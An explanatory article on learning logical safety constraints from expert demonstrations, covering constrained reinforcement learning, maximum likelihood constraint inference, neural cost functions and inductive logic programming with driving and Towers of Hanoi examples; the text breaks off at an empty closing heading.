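# Learning logical constraints from demonstrations with neuro-symbolic methods

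## Constraints, demonstrations and logical formulas

Learning constraints from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a program receives recordings of experts at work, such as drivers on a motorway or people guiding a robot arm, and infers which situations and actions they were avoiding. Researchers then use the learned constraints to train or supervise an artificial agent on the same kind of task. In much of this work, the constraint is stored in the weights of a neural network, where people cannot easily read it. A smaller group of methods writes it as a logical formula, such as "if a vehicle is ahead in the same lane, keep a safe distance from it". Baert (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, gives practical reasons for wanting a formula: a domain expert can inspect and amend it, and a developer can use it to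 trace the fault when the system behaves unexpectedly.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes a state, which for a car might include its speed, its lane and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The agent picks an action, such as braking, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The resulting sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory, or trace. This set-up is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

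A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number. Each action in each state has a cost c as well as a reward r, and the total cost has a budget ε. With E for the expected value over the trajectories that a policy produces, the problem is:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

The size of the budget determines how strict the constraint is. Suppose a car incurs a cost of 1 for every time step above the speed limit, without discounting. A budget of 0.1 allows an average of one step of speeding in ten journeys, while a budget of zero allows none. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls these soft and hard constraints, respectively. It also describes costs that are defined over a whole trajectory and are not a sum of costs at each step, which are useful for rules about order.

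A logical formula fits this scheme as a cost that is 1 where the formula is false and 0 where it is true. Hard constraints can be described even more simply. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a constraint as a set of forbidden state-action pairs and delete those actions from the agent's choices. If this leaves a state with no actions, they also delete the actions that lead into it, and repeat until nothing changes.

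Liu and colleagues use a small example to show why the cost needs its own budget instead of being subtracted from the reward as a penalty. A direct route earns 10 and a detour earns 9, yet the expert always takes the detour. Either a constraint that closes the direct route or a penalty of 1.5, which lowers the direct route's reward to 8.5, would explain this choice. In a new setting where the detour earns only 8, an agent with the penalty takes the direct route, because 8.5 is more than 8, but an agent with the constraint still takes the detour, as most people would expect of a safety rule.

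### Why people learn constraints from experts

Some constraints, such as a speed limit, are easy to write down, but others are often easier to demonstrate. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a motorway, where a small gap between cars is acceptable in slow, dense traffic and good weather but must grow when the weather is bad and the cars are fast. Experienced drivers judge the gap without a table of numbers. Baert adds that writing such rules takes domain expertise, an understanding of the risks and often some ethical judgement, and that an agent given a badly designed objective can satisfy it literally without achieving its purpose.

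A drawback of demonstrations is that they contain almost only permitted behaviour. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular road has a limit of 100 km/h, and a particular engine cannot exceed 4 m/s². Recordings of that car on that road stay within both limits and do not show which one is legal and which is mechanical. Deliberately recording violations would provide the missing data, but Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, point out that such data can be difficult or unsafe to collect in the real world.

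What the expert never does is therefore the main evidence, and it is ambiguous. A driver may stay off a road because of a ban or because it leads nowhere useful. To tell these apart, researchers compare the expert policy with a nominal policy, meaning the behaviour that would be best for the reward if there were no constraints. If the nominal policy goes straight through a place that the expert takes trouble to go round, that place is suspect. A place that neither would visit gives no information. The comparison requires a known reward, which most methods assume, and even then several different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. (Usage varies. Liu and colleagues apply "nominal policy" to the learner's current imitation of the expert, and Baert applies it to a policy that starts without constraints and takes them on as training proceeds.)

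The assumption that the expert obeys the rules can also fail, for example when the demonstrations are recordings of ordinary drivers. Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) built *SanDRA* to check driving decisions against formal traffic rules, but they left those rules out of one set of tests on recorded urban traffic because earlier work had found that many of the human drivers broke them.

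### Three kinds of formula on one short drive

A car travels in the right-hand lane behind a lorry doing 50 km/h. A faster van is ahead in the left-hand lane. The car gets too close to the lorry, brakes, signals and moves left. The table gives five readings, two seconds apart, with distances measured along the road. Its last column shows whether the first two formulas below hold; they happen to agree on this trace.

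| Step | Speed (km/h) | Lane | Indicator | Distance to lorry (m) | Distance to van (m) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | right | off | 52 | 15 | true |
| 1 | 80 | right | off | 35 | 26 | false |
| 2 | 50 | right | off | 27 | 46 | true |
| 3 | 50 | right | on | 27 | 73 | true |
| 4 | 50 | left | on | 27 | 101 | true |

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an "or" of several "and" clauses. Over measurements, it might describe permitted driving like this, where the gap is the distance to whatever is ahead in the car's own lane:

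(speed ≤ 50 and gap > 25) or (speed ≤ 80 and gap > 40)

Each test, such as "gap > 25", is a literal. The formula is true at a given step if the readings make every literal in at least one clause true. At step 0 the second clause is true, with a speed of 80 and a gap of 52. At step 1 the first clause is false because of the speed and the second because of the gap of 35, so the formula is false and the car violates the constraint. From step 2 onwards the first clause is true.

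On a plot of speed against gap, each clause is a rectangle, possibly with open sides, and the formula permits everything inside at least one of them. It therefore approximates a sloping boundary with steps. If the real rule is that the gap in metres must exceed half the speed in km/h, a car at 60 km/h with a gap of 35 metres obeys it but falls outside both rectangles. Reducing this error takes more clauses, which make the formula longer and harder to read.

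First-order logic has names for properties and relations, called predicates, and variables that stand for any object:

for every vehicle X: if ahead_in_lane(X, car) then safe_gap(car, X)

Here safe_gap is true when the distance exceeds half the speed. Evaluating the rule at one step means substituting each vehicle for X in turn. At step 0 the lorry is 52 metres ahead in the same lane, more than the required 40. The van is only 15 metres ahead, but it is in the other lane, so the "if" part is false and the rule counts as satisfied. At step 1 the lorry is only 35 metres ahead, which is too close. At step 4 the car has changed lanes, so the van is now the vehicle ahead, and its distance of 101 metres is enough.

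The same rule would cover a road with twenty vehicles. *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2024) explains that with a finite number of objects, one can always expand such a rule into variable-free copies, one for each combination of objects. The compact form still helps learning because all the copies share their parameters, so experience with lorries improves the rule for vans. Predicates also hide detail. Lin and colleagues use almost this rule, taken from the German road traffic regulations, but they define the safe distance as the car's own braking distance, plus the distance it covers during the reaction time, minus the braking distance of the vehicle ahead.

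Both formulas apply to one step at a time, so reordering the rows of the table would not change the result for any row. Temporal logic adds operators for conditions on the whole sequence.

- "Always (the safe-gap rule)" is true if the rule holds at every step. On this trace it is false, because of step 1.
- "Eventually (lane is left)" is true if the condition holds at one step or more. Step 4 makes it true.
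- "(Lane is right) until (indicator is on)" is true here. The indicator comes on at step 3, and the car was in the right-hand lane at steps 0, 1 and 2.

"Until" is the least intuitive operator. *ReasonSTL* (2026) defines it as requiring the second condition to be true at some step and the first to hold at every step before that. A car that moved left at step 2 without signalling would violate the formula. So would a car that stayed in the right-hand lane for the whole drive and never signalled, because the second condition would never be true. To permit this harmless case, the formula must also include "or always (lane is right)".

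The operators can also carry time limits. "Eventually, within steps 0 to 3, (lane is left)" is false on this trace. *TR2MTL* (2024) lists propositional, first-order and several temporal logics used for traffic rules. It notes that plain linear temporal logic cannot express such durations, while metric and signal temporal logic can. Signal temporal logic can also return a number, called the robustness, that measures how clearly a trace satisfies a formula.

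Only some safety rules need the full expressiveness of temporal logic. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) observes that formal versions of traffic and marine laws mostly rely on "always", whereas descriptions of dangerous incidents rely on "eventually" and "until". If a rule has the form "always (some condition on the current state)", a DNF or a first-order rule applied at every step captures it. Overtaking, however, involves steps that must occur in a certain order, which is why *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) uses linear temporal logic.

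### What neuro-symbolic means

Neuro-symbolic methods combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logical reasoning. People use the term loosely. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) mentions one classification with six types, but uses the narrower sense in which the symbolic part is logic. Combining logic with neural networks is difficult because a formula flips abruptly between true and false, while gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, makes many small adjustments and needs quantities that change gradually. The common solution is to replace true and false with probabilities or degrees of truth. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an alarm that should sound for a burglary or an earthquake. One network estimates the probability of a burglary from video, another estimates the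 probability of an earthquake from a seismic sensor, and the formula "burglary or earthquake" combines the two. If the events are independent and have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145, and training can use the error in that figure to correct both networks. Replacing true and false with numbers does not always preserve a formula's meaning. De Smet and De Raedt show that in one standard fuzzy logic, if two conditions are each half true, their "or" is completely true.

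In the alarm example, people supply the formula and the networks learn to work with it. A large part of neuro-symbolic research involves this kind of learning under a given formula. Derkinderen and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Developers can penalize predictions that contradict the formula during training, which encourages agreement but doesn't guarantee it. Or they can build the formula into the network as a layer, so that the output follows it by construction. *GradSTL* (2025) similarly brings temporal formulas into the training of networks.

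Learning the formula itself, which Marra and colleagues call structure learning, is harder than fitting the numbers in a fixed formula. Ordinary curve fitting can find the numbers, but to find the formula a program has to search through combinations of predicates, literals and clauses, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with the size of the formula. The advantage of structure learning is that the result depends less on clauses supplied by people, since training with poor clauses produces a poor model. Many methods fall between fitting numbers and learning the whole formula. For example, a person might specify two clauses over speed and gap and leave the thresholds to the data, or train a rule network whose weights people can read as a formula.

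### From recordings to an agent that obeys

Constraint learning is mainly the harder case, because nobody has written down the rule. A method that uses recorded demonstrations to produce an agent that follows the rule has to do four things.

1. Find what the expert avoided. Baert illustrates this with an agent on a grid that seeks the shortest path to a goal. Without constraints it goes straight ahead, while the expert makes a detour, so the method marks a cell on the straight path as probably forbidden. Such a cell is a negative example, which the demonstrations alone did not contain.
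2. Generalise from the marked cases to a rule. A list of forbidden cells is useless on another grid, whereas "never enter a cell next to a wall" carries over.
3. Connect the symbols to data. Somebody or something has to decide from measurements or images whether ahead_in_lane is true. Lin and colleagues compute lane membership from the overlap between the outline of the vehicle and a map of the lanes. A robot with only a camera has no such map.
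4. Enforce the rule, for instance by retraining the agent with the rule as a cost, by removing the forbidden actions, or by checking each action before the agent carries it out.

The steps may repeat or run in a different order. On Baert's grid, after the agent learns to avoid the first cell, it finds a new shortest path, which also differs from the expert's and shows another cell to mark. Inference and retraining repeat until the agent's path matches the demonstration.

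## Inferring what an expert avoided

An agent on a grid can follow the expert's path exactly and still have learned to avoid the wrong cells. Suppose the shortest route to the goal runs through a corridor three cells long, and the expert goes around it. Forbidding any one or more of the three cells would close the corridor, so there are seven possible explanations. Suppose the grid also has a dead end of ten cells, which nobody heading for the goal would enter. Each of those cells could be permitted or forbidden without changing anyone's path, so 7 × 2¹⁰ = 7,168 sets of forbidden cells fit the demonstrations equally well.

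Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason. More recordings of the same journey do not help much, because they mostly show the same path.

Some conclusions are nevertheless certain if the expert is optimal and the reward is known. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) reason that any trajectory better than the demonstrated one must be unsafe, since otherwise the expert would have taken it. At least one step of the better trajectory must therefore break a constraint, but it isn't clear which. If other demonstrations pass through the first two cells of the corridor, only the third can be forbidden. The method samples many better trajectories and solves an optimisation problem with whole-number unknowns to find a forbidden region that fits both the safe and the unsafe examples. It recovers a guaranteed part of the constraint and leaves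 the rest undetermined.

### Maximum likelihood constraint inference

People are rarely optimal, and a detour may simply be a mistake. Scobee and Sastry therefore look for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. They use the maximum entropy model, in which an agent prefers trajectories with a high reward but sometimes takes others. If a trajectory ξ has total reward R(ξ), and exp(x) means e to the power x, its probability is:

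P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z

β sets how strongly the agent favors trajectories with higher reward. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and at a very large β it almost always takes the best trajectory. Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(β R(ξ)) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is exact only if actions have predictable results. From here on, β is 1.

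Adding a constraint set C removes some trajectories from the sum, which leaves a smaller total Z(C). If C permits all N demonstrations and they are independent, their joint probability is:

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N

If C rules out even one demonstration, the probability of the demonstrations is zero. Their rewards are fixed, so the best constraint minimizes Z(C) while permitting every demonstration. Suppose the trajectories C rules out had a total probability of p under the nominal policy. Then Z(C) = (1 − p)Z, and each demonstration becomes 1/(1 − p) times as probable. The best constraint therefore blocks the largest share of what an unconstrained agent would have done. If all constraints were equally plausible beforehand, it is also the most probable constraint given the data.

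A driver can choose among three routes, A, B and C, with rewards of −2, −3 and −3. In all ten demonstrations, the driver takes B. Since exp(−2) is 0.135 and exp(−3) is 0.050, Z is 0.135 + 0.050 + 0.050 = 0.235, and an unconstrained driver would take A with probability 0.135/0.235, or about 58% of the time.

| Forbidden routes | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Probability that all ten take B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
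| none | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.0000002 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.000002 |
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

None of the demonstrations uses A or C, but the absence of A is stronger evidence of a constraint. Forbidding A raises the probability of B from 0.21 to 0.50, while forbidding C raises it only to 0.27, because few drivers would have taken C anyway. The method therefore forbids A first.

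The last row shows a weakness of the method. Once A is closed, closing C as well raises the probability of B to 1. In general, the likelihood is highest when the constraint forbids everything that the demonstrations do not contain, which Scobee and Sastry call the trivial solution. How strongly the recordings suggest that C is forbidden depends on where they came from. Ten independent drivers choosing between two equally good routes would all pick B only once in 1,024 cases, so their recordings are some evidence that C is forbidden, but ten recordings of one driver who habitually takes B are hardly any.

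To avoid forbidding too much, Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time and stop when the next one brings too little improvement. They measure improvement by the drop in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted frequencies of trajectories. In the three-route example, this divergence equals −ln P(B). It starts at 1.55, falls to 0.69 when A is closed and reaches 0 when C is closed too. With a threshold of 0.8, the procedure would close A, an improvement of 0.86, and leave C open. With 0.1, the value used in their grid experiments, it would close both. The divergence depends on frequencies, not the number of recordings, so a single drive along B would give the same result as ten. This helps explain why they found many false constraints when they combined a low threshold with fewer than ten demonstrations.

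In a larger environment, the candidates are single states, single actions and single features, such as "on grass". For each candidate, the program calculates the share of nominal trajectories that would include it. It discards candidates that occur in the demonstrations, forbids the remaining candidate with the largest share, and recalculates the shares. It chooses constraints one at a time because the number of combinations grows exponentially, and comparing them all would take too long. After two rounds, this greedy procedure blocks at least 75% as much probability as the best pair of constraints would, and after many rounds at least 63% as much as the best set of the same size.

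On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the procedure found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was in the bottom right corner, so agents would rarely make that move anyway. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The program detected the obstacle but marked only some of its cells, along with three cells that were free. Forbidding the marked cells was enough to make visits to the rest of the obstacle unlikely.

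The marked cells come from places where breaking the rule would have helped on this particular task, so they are not a random sample of violations, and some are marked by mistake. This makes it harder to turn them into a general rule, for instance by symbolic search.

### Cost functions stored in neural networks

A program cannot check candidates one by one when states and actions are continuous. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of forbidden pairs with a neural network. For each state and action, the network outputs a number ζ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted), and the product of these numbers along a trajectory indicates whether the whole trajectory is permitted.

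Training alternates between two steps. In one, an agent learns to maximise the reward while keeping the cost, 1 − ζ, very low. In the other, the network changes in the direction given by this gradient:

average of ∇ log ζ(ξ) over expert trajectories − average of ∇ log ζ(ξ) over the agent's trajectories

The first part raises ζ where the expert goes, and the second lowers it where the agent goes. The two parts cancel where both go equally often. The agent's trajectories serve as negative examples, even though many of their steps may be harmless. According to Liu and colleagues, this overlap can slow training and cause the network to misclassify safe states. Anwar and colleagues also penalise low values of ζ, which favours small constraints, much as the stopping rule does on a grid.

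Anwar and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" described by 113 numbers. The hidden rule forbade positions with x below −3, although moving backwards was the easier way to earn reward. The trained agents matched the expert's reward. The researchers then applied the learned constraint to two other robots, an ant with two disabled legs and a simple moving point, and these also reached expert level. In this transfer test, two comparison methods produced agents that never broke the rule but earned less than agents that ignored the rule. These methods had probably learned to forbid too much, so zero violations is weak evidence that a constraint is correct.

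The hidden rule in the ant experiment is a single literal, x ≥ −3, but to find it in the network a person has to test individual points or plot a few dimensions at a time. Liu and colleagues list similar thresholds as the hidden rules of other test environments, such as a speed of at most 40 m/s or a distance of at least 20 metres on a motorway. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), Kim, Swamy and colleagues obtained a more readable result by allowing only linear functions of the robot's position. Their method closely recovered the boundary of the rule 0.5x − y ≤ 0, but they had to know in advance that position was the relevant measurement and that the boundary was straight.

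### Random outcomes

The maximum entropy formula can mislead when the same action may have different results. Suppose a driver can take a bridge, which always gives a reward of −3, or a ferry, which gives −1 if the boat is waiting and −5 if it has just left. The ferry's two outcomes are equally likely, so its average reward is also −3, and neither route is better on average. But weighting each outcome by its probability and by exp(reward) gives the ferry a 79% chance of being chosen, because exp(−1) is much larger than exp(−3). This calculation treats the driver as able to choose whether the boat is waiting. A few recordings of drivers who happened to use the bridge would then count too heavily as evidence that drivers avoid the ferry.

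Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, correct this by modelling each action as a choice made before its result is known. In their simplest version, φ(s, a) is a list of non-negative features, λ is a list of weights and λ·φ(s, a) is the cost. With the weight on randomness set to 1, the policy π follows from these equations, where s′ is the next state:

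Q(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ·φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of an action and V is the value of a state. The averaging over outcomes, E, now happens before the exponential, so the bridge and the ferry both have a value of −3 and a probability of one half. After each round of training, a feature's weight rises if the feature is more common in the agent's trajectories than in the expert's. For example, the weight for driving in the bus lane rises if it makes up a tenth of the agent's steps and none of the expert's. Weights never fall below zero. If the cost is not a weighted sum of known features, a neural network replaces φ.

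Baert and colleagues tested the method on a grid where the agent sometimes moved to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it had chosen. As they increased the randomness, their method lost only a little reward and made slightly more violations, while two methods based on the ordinary maximum entropy model got much worse. Their method also did far better than the others in a motorway simulation built from recorded German traffic. The experts in this simulation were agents that the researchers had trained with the true constraint, not the recorded drivers. Some scenes began with the constraint already broken, so no agent could avoid violations entirely. The result is good evidence that the method works in unpredictable traffic, but little evidence that it can learn unwritten rules from human drivers. The proof that the method converges covers only small problems with discrete states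 and actions.

### Several tasks with one constraint

Demonstrations with other goals can remove the ambiguity about places that the expert had no reason to visit, which better models of the expert do not. Suppose another driver has a delivery to make near route C, so that the rewards of A, B and C are now −2, −5 and −3. This driver takes C, so C must be permitted. Both drivers avoided A, although it was the best route for each. With A closed, the model predicts that the second driver will take C 88% of the time, so the closure is nearly enough to explain that driver's choice.

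Kim and colleagues turn this idea into a two-player game, in which the "players" are two optimisation procedures. One trains a policy π and the other chooses a constraint c from a given class. Let J(π, f) be the expected total of a quantity f over the trajectories of π, let π_E be the expert policy and let r be the known reward. For a single task, the game is:

max over c and λ ≥ 0, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

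The policy player looks for behaviour with a high reward and a low cost. The constraint player assigns costs to make the agent's total cost exceed the expert's by as much as possible, which means penalising high-reward behaviour that the expert did not show. The multiplier λ sets the weight of the cost.

With one task, the game can end in the same trivial solution as before. Agents usually act with some randomness during training, so they have a small chance of reaching every accessible state, and the constraint player can gain by forbidding every state that the expert did not visit. With K tasks, each task has its own reward, policy and λ, but all share one c, and the objective is the sum over the tasks. The constraint player now loses more on the second driver's task by forbidding that driver's route than it gains on the first task.

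Kim and colleagues tried this in a maze with ten tasks, each with a different start and goal pair. The simulated robot could pass through the walls, but incurred a penalty that the learner did not observe. Using all ten tasks, the method approximately recovered the walls. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and taking the average or maximum of their outputs also failed. Together, those networks were trained on the same data, so the tasks have to constrain each other during training.

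Other researchers have since built on the game. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the constraint player as a classifier that separates states the agent visits from states the expert visits. *ILCL* (2025) learns logical constraints on the order of events.

### When the data determine the constraint

Kim and colleagues also worked out that, in a problem with discrete states and actions, identifying a constraint uniquely, apart from its scale, requires as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs. All the experts must be optimal, each must be held back by the constraint, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. A 9-by-9 grid with eight possible moves would require 648 such experts.

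They conclude that exact recovery is "a red herring on realistic problems" and instead prove weaker results about behaviour. On a single task, with enough rounds of training, an agent that uses the learned constraint earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint barely more. A similar guarantee holds on average for new tasks if they come from the same distribution as the training tasks and the true constraint is among the candidates considered. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a small set of short formulas would need fewer tasks than a very large class.

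This argument is reasonable if the only aim is a well-behaved agent, but less convincing if a person will read and approve the constraint. A formula such as "never enter a cell next to a wall" also applies to cells that no expert had any reason to enter, and a guarantee about average behaviour does not make the formula true there.

Other methods keep track of the ambiguity. Liu and colleagues describe Bayesian methods that return a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single answer. They also describe a method by Subramanian and colleagues (2024) that takes a desired confidence level and returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. If the result is too strict to be useful, more demonstrations are needed. In theoretical work, Yue and colleagues (2024) defined the set of all constraints that fit the expert's behaviour, but Liu and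 colleagues note that it mainly concerns simplified discrete environments.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the field still had few guarantees of recovering constraints accurately in October 2026, and many methods let a partly trained agent explore, which can cause real violations during training. Their method uses only safe demonstrations. It first learns from them how actions change the state near the demonstrated trajectories. It then generates small variations of the demonstrations that would earn more reward and treats these imagined trajectories as negative examples, so no robot has to carry them out.

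The method also uses a condition from optimisation theory. If an expert could gain reward by making a small change but does not, a constraint must be preventing it, so the constraint's boundary probably passes through that point. In simulation, the learned constraints led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed data. These constraints are again neural networks. If the form of the constraint is known and only some numbers, such as a speed limit, are missing, Zhang and colleagues can instead solve for them directly.

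Methods also differ in how cautious they make an agent while the constraint is uncertain. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) gives each action in each state a value that combines expected reward with an estimate of safety. The agent weighs caution against the much higher reward it expects from trajectories that may include unsafe steps. At the cautious extreme, Lindner and colleagues (2024) treat all behaviour outside the range of the demonstrations as unsafe. Their method does not require knowing the expert's reward, but Kim and colleagues object that an agent limited to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour may do very badly on a new task.

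## Finding rules by symbolic search

Once constraint inference has marked some state-action pairs as forbidden, inductive logic programming (ILP) can generalise them to rules. An ILP program takes positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, and searches for logical rules that accept the positive examples and reject the negative ones. Without negative examples, a rule that permits everything would fit the demonstrations perfectly.

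Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, use constraint inference to get negative examples. Their method marks one state-action pair as forbidden, searches for rules that explain why it is forbidden, forbids everything else the rules cover, and repeats. Some other ILP methods treat anything missing from the demonstrations as false, but a small set of demonstrations can easily leave out permitted actions.

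### How ILASP chooses a program

The method's rule learner is ILASP, which Law, Russo and Broda (2020) describe in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*. It uses answer set programming, a language in which people describe a problem and a solver lists the solutions, called answer sets. Suppose a car near a junction is in one of 25 cells, the traffic lights are in one of two states, and the car either drives north, east, south or west or stays where it is. This description has 25 × 2 × 5 = 250 answer sets, one for each combination. Adding a constraint removes some of them. In the notation of the language, a constraint is a rule with nothing in front of the symbol ":-", which means "if":

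`:- go(west).`

No answer set may now contain go(west), which leaves 200.

Besides the background knowledge and the examples, ILASP needs a mode bias, which specifies the predicates that may appear in a rule and how they may be combined. From this it builds a list of every rule it could learn. A solution has to meet three conditions:

1. Every rule in the solution comes from that list.
2. Each positive example matches at least one answer set of the background knowledge and the learned rules together. Everything the experts did therefore remains possible.
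3. No negative example matches any answer set, so everything marked as forbidden becomes impossible.

Many programs may qualify, and ILASP looks for the one with the fewest literals. In an example by Law and colleagues, someone flips three coins twice, and the first coin lands on heads both times. The shortest program that fits both results allows every coin to land on either side. If the first coin has two heads, ILASP needs a negative example to learn that.

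The preference for short programs has the side effect of favoring broader constraints, because each extra literal narrows what a constraint forbids. The rule above forbids 50 of the 250 combinations, while "do not go west when the lights are in state 1" forbids 25. If both reject the same negative example, ILASP selects the broader constraint unless a demonstration contradicts it.

### One round on the Towers of Hanoi

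In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Baert and colleagues used three disks and three pegs, and numbered the disks from 0 (the largest) to 2 (the smallest). The learner starts with the rule that only the top disk of a pile can move, but not the rule about sizes.

The method first works out what an agent would do without that rule. It does not need a known reward, because it assigns a reward of 1 for reaching a state in which a demonstration ended and 0 for everything else. Without the rule, the agent needs only five moves, while a player who obeys it needs seven. The agent puts disk 2 on the middle peg, disk 1 on top of it and disk 0 on the right-hand peg, and then moves disk 1 and disk 2 onto disk 0.

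Next, the method uses Scobee and Sastry's likelihood criterion to choose one state-action pair to forbid. It chooses the pair from the third move, when disk 0 goes to the right while disk 1 lies on disk 2.

A hand-written mapping translates this pair and all the demonstrated pairs into facts about each disk's position. The background knowledge defines on(D1, D2) as true when D1 is somewhere above D2 on the same peg. In the negative example, on(1, 2) is true. The demonstrations contain on(2, 1), on(1, 0) and on(2, 0), but never a lower-numbered disk above a higher-numbered one.

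ILASP may use only the predicate "on" and comparisons between disk numbers. A ban on all stacking would contradict the demonstrations, which start with a pile. The program it finds has one rule:

`:- V1 < V2, on(V1, V2).`

V1 and V2 stand for any two disks, so no disk may lie on one with a higher number, which means a smaller one.

Finally, the method translates the rule back into forbidden state-action pairs, which are those that the background knowledge allows but the rule excludes. It deletes those actions and calculates a new nominal policy for the next round. The researcher sets the number of rounds in advance. Three disks can stand on three pegs in 60 arrangements, and the rule excludes 33 of them, although it was learned from one negative example. This generalization depends on the mode bias. "Disk 1 may not lie on disk 2" would also have explained the example, but ILASP could not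 produce this rule because the mode bias allowed variables but not named disks.

The simple reward also has a drawback, because it assumes that experts care only about reaching their destination. If drivers take a longer road for the view, the method may wrongly infer that the shorter one is forbidden.

### Learning the rules of two junctions

The larger experiments used SUMO, a traffic simulator whose built-in car controllers served as the experts. One junction had traffic lights and two-way roads. The other had one-way roads, and drivers had to give way to cars from the right. These are some of the learned rules:

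| Junction | Learned rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lights | `:- go(north), onRoad(west).` | Do not turn off the western road into the field to the north |
| Lights | `:- beforeJunction(west), go(east), tls1.` | Do not enter from the west when the lights are in state 1 (red for this road) |
| Priority | `:- carOnTheRight, not go(zero).` | Stand still if a car is coming from the right |
| Priority | `:- go(west).` | Never drive west |

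The program for the junction with lights has 13 rules, nine about staying on the road and four about red lights. The other program has seven rules. "Never drive west" is correct there because the roads are one-way, but it would be absurd as a general traffic rule. The priority rule does not mention the junction, so whether it makes sense depends on when the hand-written predicate carOnTheRight is true.

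To measure accuracy, Baert and colleagues compared the rules with 10,000 simulated trajectories, counting a combination of state and action as permitted if it occurred in at least one of them. With up to 50 demonstrations, accuracy ranged from roughly 0.7 to nearly 1 at the junction with lights and was at least roughly 0.97 at the simpler one. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because 16 of the 25 cells are off the road, so the rule "stay on the road" alone classifies 64% of the combinations correctly.

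With few demonstrations, the rules forbade many permitted actions. For instance, if the lights happened to be green in every recording, the method could conclude that a car must never be in front of a red light. That rule prevents cars from driving through red lights, but it also forbids them from waiting at one. More demonstrations reduced these false bans. With too few rounds, the rules permitted actions that they should have forbidden.

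Baert and colleagues then trained agents by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that stores an estimated value for each action in each state. Some agents had no constraints, some could not use the pairs found by inference alone, and some could not use any action forbidden by the learned rules. The table gives the probability of breaking at least one true traffic rule, averaged over 400 agents.

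| Agent | Lights, during training | Lights, after training | Priority, during training | Priority, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.32 | 0.036 | 0.13 | 0.0043 |
| Inferred pairs only | 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.0036 |
| Learned rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inferred pairs came from the same number of rounds as the rules but helped little, so most of the benefit came from generalising. The zeros follow directly from deleting the actions, provided the learned rules cover all the true ones. Agents with the rules also learned their task considerably faster, so the rules did not generally block the routes the agents needed.

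A third junction combined features of the first two on a larger grid. To transfer the rules, people only had to redefine the predicates, for example by stating which cells of the new map were road. Without rules, the probability of a violation was 0.22 during training and 0.024 afterwards. Rules from the junction with lights reduced the probability during training to 0.018, rules from the priority junction reduced it to 0.004, and both together reduced it to zero. After training, none of the agents with rules committed a violation, even those that had never received the rule about red lights. Those agents could still learn that rule from the penalty these experiments gave for breaking a true rule.

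The search was slow. ILASP took most of the running time, which reached several hours with ten rounds at the junction with lights, even though that problem has only 250 combinations. Learning the rules and then training an agent took at least as long as training an agent without them. Learning the rules is worthwhile when violations during training are dangerous, or when several agents can use them.

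### What people still write by hand

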